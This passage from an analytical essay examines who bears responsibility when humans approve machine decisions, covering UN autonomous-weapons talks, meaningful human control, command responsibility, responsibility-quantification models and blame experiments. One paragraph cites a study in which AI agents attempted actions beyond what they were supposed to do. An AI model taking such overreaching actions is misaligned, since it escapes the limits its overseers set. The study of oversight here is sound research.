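Both phrases also leave a gap for officers who approve targets, because the directive and the UN talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Under most definitions, software that lists targets for an officer to approve isn't a weapon, however little the officer adds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not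 released it by late September, according to IANS.

### The UN talks after November 2026

In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

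The text became weaker at the experts' last session, in September 2026. IANS, relaying The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day. They removed requirements that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack and that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The final version also no longer mentions explainability, traceability or how states design and develop the weapons. It still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch criticized these cuts but still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

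For approvers, the loss of the explainability and reliability requirements may matter more than the loss of the human review requirement, which an officer could have satisfied in 20 seconds, just as a token signature satisfies the "solely automated" rules that Green criticizes. An officer can't sensibly approve the output of an unreliable system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, and explainability and reliability depend on people who worked on the system long before he saw it.

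The treaty's review conference followed in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how their proposal was weakened during the last night. In the text at around 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 states would only "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press describes the same outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks will continue until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Because the treaty's members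 decide by consensus, any one of them can block a result.

### Tracking and tracing

The diplomats left open what makes human control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would stop for a child in the road has this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a system of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions for meaningful control.

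- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. When a fact that ought to change the decision changes, the system's behavior should change too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

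Tracking is about how the system behaves. Tracing ensures that somebody can answer for that behavior, which guards against the responsibility gaps that Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow described. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision.

One test for tracking is to change one fact about a marked person and see whether the outcome changes. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, an officer rejects a target who turns out to be a woman but approves a man who turns out to be a civil defense worker or to have bought a militant's old phone. The procedure therefore responds to the target's sex but to almost none of the facts that make it wrong to kill him, so adding the officer to the software hardly improves tracking.

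The approving officer also does little to help the system pass the tracing test. He may have known that the system was wrong about one time in ten, and he surely knew that people might blame him for a wrongful death. But he couldn't tell which targets were wrong, and he had no say over the cutoff or the procedure. The people who best fit the tracing test are those who received the results of the sample and authorized the use of the lists. If they understood the error rate and its consequences, the system passes the tracing test because of them, though it still fails the tracking test. In that case there is no responsibility gap, because the people who best understood the risk are higher up.

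### Control before the approval

On this account, good design can do more for human control than a final approval step. At Minab, a link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have flagged the building as a school before any approver saw it. Software could also refuse to propose a site when the latest images are too old, or withhold a name when the only evidence is a phone that has changed hands. So that responsibility can be traced to a person, a named commander trained on the system's error rates could set the cutoff and sign for it. Officers could then spend their time on the doubtful cases.

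The Uber crash shows the same contrast outside war. If Volvo's automatic brakes had been left on, the car would have tracked the most important reason, a pedestrian in the road, better than it did with a human in the loop.

If a well-designed system can meet both conditions without anyone approving individual attacks, then a fully autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this conclusion, but many campaigners dislike it. Article 36 had wanted control over each individual attack. Another objection is that respect requires a person to consider each death, which is the dignitary role that Crootof and colleagues describe. But a 20-second check that the target is male shows him very little respect, so this objection supports giving officers the time and evidence to consider each case, not keeping the brief check.

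### Are the conditions too vague to test?

The conditions don't specify which reasons count as "relevant reasons". If the army's main aim was to produce many targets quickly, Lavender responded to that reason very well, and a commander could claim that it tracked his intentions. The conditions also don't specify how many facts a system must respond to, or how well the responsible person must understand it, so two inspectors could study the same targeting unit and disagree about whether it meets them.

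Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track moral reasons, not just what its users want. In war, the law supplies a minimum list of these reasons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible steps to verify targets and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. An inspector can test a particular procedure against each of these rules, for example by asking whether it would reveal that a barracks had become a school or that a family was in the house. Later work makes the conditions more practical. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), for example, propose that designers explicitly state the situations in which a system may operate, and that a person's responsibility match their actual ability and authority to control it.

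This reply works well for clear failures. A procedure that responds only to a target's sex would fail under any plausible reading of "relevant reasons". The reply works less well for borderline cases, where a system identifies most civilians and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. "Reasonable care" in malpractice law is vague in the same way, but courts still use it, with the help of decades of earlier cases. Military targeting has few such cases, and armies keep most of the evidence secret.

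### Command responsibility

Criminal law can place blame on people above the approver. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

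These requirements are close to the control and knowledge conditions, applied one level up. A commander who had seen the sample results would have known the error rate, and could have raised the cutoff or required a proper check. Two of Abraham's sources also said that the army had decided it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A decision like that doesn't come from the officer who approves the name. (The army's IDF website says that its strikes follow the rules of proportionality and precautions.)

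Command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believes a false verdict may not have committed one. In that case the doctrine doesn't make the commander liable, even if the commander's own procedure made the mistake likely. Courts have also been cautious in judging what commanders could have done. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to control troops in another country.

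Commanders also have duties that don't depend on a subordinate's guilt. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but customary law also binds states to take feasible precautions. This duty applies to both the commander who designs the approval procedure and the officer who carries it out. If the army could feasibly have spent ten minutes on each name, a rule that required less is evidence that whoever made it breached the duty.

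None of this automatically clears the officer, since obeying orders is no defense when an order is manifestly unlawful. But the officer's share of the blame depends on what he could have found out, and the commander's on what the sample showed and what the commander did about it. A prosecutor would need the record of that sample, the reasons for the cutoff and the instructions to the officers, all of which the army controls.

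## How to measure what an approver contributed to the outcome

How much blame an officer deserves for approving a target, compared with the commander who set the procedure, depends partly on how much difference the officer made. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's share in decisions made with a machine, and applies it to a weapon that finds targets but leaves the final choice to an operator.

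### The approver's share

The formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain you are about an outcome before you learn it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to zero, because you can usually guess the result. To calculate entropy, you multiply each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign.

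If Z is the final action, the approver's share is

H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once you know all the machine's inputs and outputs. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the human. The human's share is 0 when the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 when the output has no bearing on the action.

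Suppose an AI recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and the approver overrides 2 percent of each kind of recommendation. The final decisions still split evenly, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 98 percent confidence, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.14 bits. This makes the approver's share about 0.14. If she overrides 20 percent of each kind, her share rises to about 0.72.

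An approver's share does not depend on whether her overrides are right. If she overrides one recommendation in five at random, her share is 0.72, the same as that of a colleague who overrides one in five after reading the files. Her share rises to 1 if she overrides half of them at random, but falls back to 0 if she overrides all of them, because her decisions are again perfectly predictable from the machine's.

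The problem doesn't arise in Douer and Meyer's own calculations, because they assume a rational operator who has some information of her own and combines it perfectly with the machine's. They also claim to measure only causal responsibility, not moral responsibility. Under their assumptions, if the operator and the machine weigh mistakes the same way, her share drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. This is a useful warning that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee human control. But the problem matters when someone calculates a share from the records of real approvers, who are sometimes careless or tired. The model also ignores time, so an approver who takes twenty seconds gets the same share as one who takes an hour if their decisions are the same.

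### Counting errors

An approver's contribution depends on the errors she adds as well as the ones she catches. Suppose an AI delivers 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong. The approver catches 10 of the 50 but wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 9.5 errors on average. Her review therefore reduces the expected total only from 50 to 49.5, and she is now on record as having approved the 40 wrong verdicts she missed.

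She overrides 19.5 verdicts in total, or about 2 percent. If the overrides are split evenly between two equally common recommendations, her share is still 0.14. Other approvers could have the same override rate and share but very different results.

| How the approver picks 19.5 verdicts to override | Errors caught | Right verdicts overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
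| At random | 1 | 18.5 | 67.5 |
| Only wrong ones | 19.5 | 0 | 30.5 |

The approver in the example catches ten times as many errors as she would by guessing, but not enough to make up for the ones she introduces. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect effective oversight to reduce the risks of human intervention as well as those of the AI.

The count treats all errors alike, which may be unfair to her. If most of her catches save innocent claimants from losing their income, and most of her mistakes let a small fraud through, she does more good than the total shows.

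Real approvers may catch more than one error in five. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether an AI agent could take particular actions, some of which went beyond what it was supposed to do. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about, so they stopped about 60 percent. Another group, who relied on permission rules they had written themselves, approved 133 of the 199 that still reached them. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so the figures are only a rough guide.

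### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged whether rectangles were intact items, which tended to be short, or defective ones, which tended to be long. The heights overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. For half the students, the rectangles were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with both a good machine, right 87 percent of the time, and a poor one, right 69 percent of the time.

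| Rectangles | Machine | Student's ideal share | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy to tell apart | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy to tell apart | Good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except where students with hard rectangles used the good machine. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the light far too often, so they did worse than the machine would have done alone. Their larger share was therefore a sign of worse work. A second experiment with 30 students gave nearly the same figure, 43 percent.

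The second experiment also included a machine that was just as good at telling items apart but was tuned to miss almost no defects, so about half its red lights were false alarms. The students relied on it much less, and their share rose to 85 percent. Similarly, a benefits office that tunes its software to flag every possible fraud leaves more of the real decision to the reviewer, even if it doesn't give her enough time to make it.

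Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had relied on the machine and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the averages for six conditions, the correlation between their answers and their measured shares was 0.94, compared with 0.98 between predicted and measured shares. But how responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. They were mostly engineering students, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. A benefits reviewer rarely finds out, so her sense of her own contribution is probably less accurate.

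### An operator with no share at all

At an Israeli dairy, an alert tells the control room operator that a milk tank is empty, and he presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 tanks raises a false alert. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated that about 99.97 percent of alerts are right. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs about 5,000 shekels on average. Checking the tank first takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty. The operator is much more likely to be wrong than the sensor, so at these costs he should flush the tank even when he suspects that it still has milk in it. If he always does so, his measured contribution to the outcome is zero.

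The researchers then described a case to five people at the dairy in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The dairy's control room operator thought such a worker bore little responsibility, but the other four put most or all of it on him. Five opinions are weak evidence, but the managers had a reason for theirs. The operator in the case could have asked the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier.

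The calculation leaves out the option of checking with the supervisor. But the dairy has about 144 alerts a day, and following one without asking loses only about 1.3 shekels on average. Checking each one would probably cost more than that in working time. The managers are right only if something about this alert should have made the operator suspicious.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge that a share calculated over many alerts can't show how much a person contributed to a single decision. For that, they propose two other measures: how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew.

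In an example from Douer and Meyer, a machine flags an item. The machine's record suggests a 72 percent chance that the flag is right, what the person sees suggests only 1 percent, and the two together give 8 percent. The person rejects the flag, which turns out to have been right. By their measures, the person supplied 79 percent of the information and acted entirely reasonably. Decisions like this go wrong about one time in twelve, so a large contribution to a bad outcome does not prove fault. An investigator would struggle to use this method, though, because the measures require exact probabilities for what the person saw.

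### How much an alternative would have helped

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by comparing what a person did with what they could have done instead. For each alternative, they calculate how much lower the chance of the harm would have been, then reduce that figure if the alternative would have taken more effort or time or put the person in more danger. The highest result is the person's degree of blameworthiness, from 0 to 1. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, acting would have lowered the chance of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but the sacrifice required removes most or all of the blame. Whoever applies the definition decides how much weight to give such sacrifices.

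Take an approver who has good reason to think that the AI is right 99 percent of the time, and who sees nothing unusual in the case in front of her. If she approves a fraud verdict, she runs a 1 percent risk of penalizing an innocent claimant. No alternative can lower that risk by more than one percentage point, so her blameworthiness can't exceed 0.01. If reading the file would reveal four errors out of five, the risk would fall to 0.2 percent, and her blameworthiness for not reading it is 0.008, before any reduction for the time it takes. (Rejecting the verdict unread would remove the risk altogether, but it would also let nearly every real fraudster off. The definition deals with one outcome at a time, so that counts separately.)

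An approver who never opens a file has only a tiny degree of blameworthiness for each case, which looks far too lenient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework can also cover a strategy followed over time. Over 1,000 fraud verdicts, never reading the file leads to about ten wrongful penalties on average, and always reading it leads to about two. The chance of five or more wrongful penalties is about 97 percent if she never reads the file and 5 percent if she always does. Her blameworthiness for that outcome is the difference, about 0.92, before allowing for the burden of reading every file.

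How much she is to blame then depends heavily on what she would have had to sacrifice to avoid the errors. At ten minutes a file, reading 1,000 files takes about 167 hours. If her office doesn't allow her those hours, she could lose her job for reading everything, so she is less to blame. The manager who set the quota could have avoided the same errors by hiring another reviewer, with much less personal sacrifice.

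Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. He has no good reason for that belief, so they would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. Similarly, an approver who ignores a memo putting the error rate at 10 percent and trusts the 99 percent accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure should be judged by the memo's figure.

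Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works less well for groups. If every fisherman in a village rightly expects the others to overfish, none of them could save the fish stocks by holding back, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness, although the group is almost fully to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. An approver who rightly expects her manager to reverse any rejection is in the same position as one of the fishermen. So is a reviewer who votes on a panel, since removing one reviewer rarely changes the majority's verdict, according to *Knowing What You Know* (2026).

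### What the approver's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, sorts arrangements by what the human's answer could change, but doesn't calculate anyone's contribution. It borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't work out. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and carry on with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the machine doesn't count as a result.

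- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine makes no real queries, and the human can only let it finish or stop it. In mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function, one with a fixed output for every input, whatever the human thinks.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine makes one real query at the very end, and the human's answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a computer turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and adopts the answer unchanged.
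- **Involved interaction.** The machine can make any number of real queries and keeps working between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which each question can depend on earlier answers.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or refuse, that is trivial monitoring. If it offers several to choose from, that is endpoint action. If the driver and planner work out together when to leave, where to stop and which roads to avoid, that is involved interaction.

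The benefits reviewer, with her two buttons, could fit either of the simpler types. She is a trivial monitor if "reject" only halts the case, but she takes an endpoint action if it officially clears the claimant. The word "trivial" is misleading here, because halting the case may be all the claimant needs, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that being able to stop a machine is a crucial safety role.

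They prefer involved interaction where possible, because someone who has answered questions along the way can see more of how the machine reached its result. It is also more practical, since twenty yes-or-no questions are manageable, but a single choice among all the possible combinations of answers would mean a list of more than a million options. But involved interaction makes responsibility harder to trace. After thirty exchanges between person and machine, it may be impossible to tell which answer led to the harm, whereas an endpoint action leaves one clear decision that can be traced to a named person.

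That trade-off is real, but an approver doesn't necessarily deserve blame for a decision just because it is easy to trace to her. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the human a scapegoat in any of these arrangements. For cases where nobody can separate the causes, they point to British court cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, without proof of whose asbestos had caused the disease.

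The classification also can't show how people behave. A reviewer who could reject the machine's verdicts but approves every one is still classified as taking an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can be hard to classify, since a machine may request human input and then not use it.

### What a low override rate cannot show

Often the only available record of an approver's work is her override rate, the share of verdicts she rejects or changes. A low rate can mean that she is rubber-stamping or, as with VioGén, that the machine is usually right. If the machine is wrong in one case out of a hundred, an approver who makes no mistakes has the same override rate as one who overrides 1 percent of verdicts at random.

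High override rates are no easier to interpret. Clinicians override between 46 and 96 percent of medication warnings, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). The usual explanation is that the warnings are poor or doctors are tired of them. The paper, whose corresponding author works for a company, instead treats each override as evidence of an expert's judgment about a patient. Both explanations can apply to different doctors in the same hospital. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases.

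An override rate is more informative when compared with the AI's error rate. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, the AI was wrong 5 percent of the time and the approver overrode about 2 percent. Even if all her overrides were right, she caught at most about 40 percent of the errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this comparison, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That conclusion is too strong for very reliable machines. Only about one alert in 4,000 at the dairy was false, so even a perfect checker would usually review a hundred alerts without finding a false one.

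The same paper suggests planting known errors among the verdicts and counting how many the reviewer catches. A benefits office that planted 50 errors would soon learn whether its reviewer catches 10 or 40, but it would have to withdraw the false verdicts before they harmed anyone. It would also need to check whether reviewers were able to change outcomes, as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes.

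## Experiments on who is blamed and who feels responsible

Juries, journalists and colleagues blame people without first calculating anyone's share of the responsibility. Elish argued from a handful of real accidents that blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Psychologists have tested this with invented cases, changing one detail, such as whether a driver's partner is a person or a computer, to see whether people judge the driver differently. Others have asked people in the loop how responsible they feel.

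### Overseeing a drone with one option or six

In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video, a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it grayed out all but four, two or one, supposedly because the rest were unsafe. The right action was always among those still available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

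Participants then rated how much they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with one option felt less responsible than every other group, while those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. The one-option group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about it.

This group decided faster and more accurately in the first nine flights, but the design nearly guaranteed that, because they only had to accept an action that was always right, while everyone else could pick a wrong one. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy, even though it removed four wrong answers.

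People with one option were in much the same position as the benefits reviewer with her two buttons. All the groups could reject everything on offer but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to add such options. If two buttons are enough to make someone feel responsible, a company could add a useless second button and get an overseer who accepts responsibility but can't prevent anything.

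The tenth flight suggests this could work. Nothing on the screen could have saved the drone, so people with six options had no more control over that crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. (Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have prevented.) How responsible Douer and Meyer's students felt didn't closely match how much they contributed either.

The one-option group felt less responsible but did not hold the AI's developer more responsible, since all groups rated the developer about equally. The paper's abstract reports no difference between groups in how responsible they held the AI itself, but its results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed, so a professional might react differently.

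### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Other people may blame an operator whatever the operator feels. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of a 2020 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues gave 786 Americans stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the standby driver watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver stays on course toward a pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve, so both are at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The two ratings were similar, and the table combines them.

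| Main driver | Standby driver | Main driver's rating | Standby driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The second row describes a car like the Uber in Tempe or a Tesla on Autopilot. Participants blamed the human much more than the machine, as Elish would expect, but they blamed a human standby driver just as much when the main driver was another human. Pairing a human with a machine reduced only the machine's blame, from 68 to 57. In a second study, with 779 people, a fully autonomous car received a blame score of 76 for hitting the pedestrian, while a car with a human on standby received 60 for the same failure.

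The human therefore draws blame away from the machine, but only when both have erred. When the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants put nearly all the blame on that driver, whether human (87) or machine (84). In a third study, 973 people read about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and whether the driver was human made no significant difference.

These stories leave out how hard it is to take over from a machine. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take that difficulty into account. They gave each of 250 people one of five versions of a crash in which the car suddenly demands that the driver take over, and the driver fails. In one version, the driver had been paying full attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short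 or a long time, either by the entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to take over. But their judgment of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver, and they didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. They blamed a driver whose mind had drifted to dinner or a vacation about as much as one who had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news.

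Beckers and colleagues conclude that this may be unreasonable. It looks reasonable enough for the driver who was reading the news, since he made himself less able to respond, as Vasquez did. The daydreamer has a better case, because watching a machine for long stretches makes minds wander. Participants also held the attentive driver mainly responsible, though less so than the distracted ones. Many explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and knew he would have to supervise it. They were judging him by his role, much as American aviation law judges the pilot in command. Most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car, and they might have been more forgiving with more experience.

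### Mock jurors and radiologists

A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI is closer to an approver. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the researchers varied whether there was an AI, what it had found and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

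| What jurors heard about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Part of the rise to 75 percent is fair, because a radiologist who dismissed an alert had a reason to look again and so a better chance of knowing about the bleed than one who received no alert. But jurors may have assumed that the bleed was obvious because a machine had found it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That would explain why jurors became more lenient when they learned that the AI makes mistakes.

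The second row shows the approver's situation, in which a radiologist agrees with an AI's mistaken all-clear. Jurors blamed that radiologist slightly less often than one who missed the bleed without AI.

Bernstein's group then changed how the radiologist worked with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a similar case put to 282 people. The share who sided with the patient was 22 percentage points lower when the radiologist had looked at the scan twice instead of once, according to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026). The AI had flagged the bleed, and AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second look would help a radiologist whose AI had missed it. The study measured only what jurors thought of a second look. Looking twice may well catch more bleeds, but a hospital could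 require it purely as legal protection.

### Doctors who accept the AI's advice

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied explicit approval. In their story, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. The 2,808 participants were American and German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans' average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received:

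| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's backing added about 0.4 points for either dose. Following the AI's advice therefore protected the doctor, even when the advice departed from normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice to be about equally reasonable. When it recommended the standard dose, all three rated the doctor who rejected the advice lower than the one who accepted it. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same story with 2,000 people.

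The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, who often decide in effect whether a doctor was careless. The physicians were more lenient than the laypeople and rated accepting the AI's advice equally highly for both doses. But the story covers only one cancer case and a tool the hospital used routinely. It also leaves open how long the doctor should have spent checking the recommendation.

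### When blame moves to the machine

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) found that people blame an approver less when she has less to do. They told 300 adults about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, the AI only searched and organized documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In the second, the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, change or reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

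On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.6, 4.4 and 3.9 across the three versions, and the AI's at 2.0, 3.2 and 4.8. In the third version, the one most like the benefits office, they held the AI more responsible than the reviewer who had confirmed its verdict.

Beckers and colleagues found the opposite, that reduced ability didn't reduce blame. One possible reason is that people make allowances when an employer withholds authority, as with the reviewer, but not when an operator stops paying attention, as with the driver. Liu and Li can't confirm this because they changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene at once. They propose varying the reviewer's real power separately. They also kept poor records, so they can't say why 18 of the 318 people they screened dropped out, or whether those people had already read a story.

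Other results also count against a general habit of blaming humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. But an approver is supposed to supervise the machine, so the two-driver cars are a better comparison.

Blame can also move to the employer. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarizes earlier research on medical errors involving AI. That research found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible. It also found that institutions get more blame when the harm involves AI.

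### More blame than the machine, or more than they deserve?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people shift responsibility onto a machine's human partner. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They weren't told which member was at fault, and they divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100. They gave an employee 51 to 55 points when the other member was a human colleague, and about 65 when it was an AI. People who imagined being on the team took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a human.

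But the slider only lets participants divide blame between the AI and the human. Any blame they don't put on the AI goes to the human, because they can't assign it to the bank, the software vendor or nobody. When Awad and colleagues had people rate each driver separately, the human's blame stayed about the same and only the machine's fell. The employee's extra points may therefore reflect reluctance to hold a machine responsible rather than a harsher view of the employee. The effect also seems much smaller when the AI only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), the share of responsibility participants assigned to a human adviser was only two or three points larger than the share they assigned to an AI adviser.

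People tend to blame a human more than a machine when the two have failed together. The evidence that they blame humans more than their control warrants is weaker, because it comes mainly from studies of drivers and depends partly on whether daydreaming counts as an excuse. None of the studies of doctors and reviewers shows people adding blame because someone approved a machine's verdict. But the radiologists could read the scan themselves, and no story described an approver who had only twenty seconds and a score to go on. The closest to that is Liu and Li's third version, in which the reviewer still scored 3.9 out of 7 for a decision that a machine had largely made. That may be too much if her employer expected her only to check the procedure, but not if she could have read the evidence and refused to sign.

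All these experiments measure opinion, not what courts do. The mock jurors read a short case summary, while real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with one another. Courts can also consider parties that the questionnaires leave out. Liu and Li's participants could blame only the reviewer or the AI, and Nyilasy and colleagues' participants could blame only the two team members. Neither study let participants assign responsibility to the organization that had paired the two, although the Paris appeals court did hold Air France responsible.

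## People who judge AI work with the help of another AI

AI developers also pair people with machines in AI-assisted evaluation, where a person judges an AI's work while another AI, or the same one, points out flaws or argues a case. Much of what the approver knows about the work therefore comes from an AI. The approver's verdict can influence how the developer trains its next model, or it can clear a product for release.

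### Who decides what the reviewer sees

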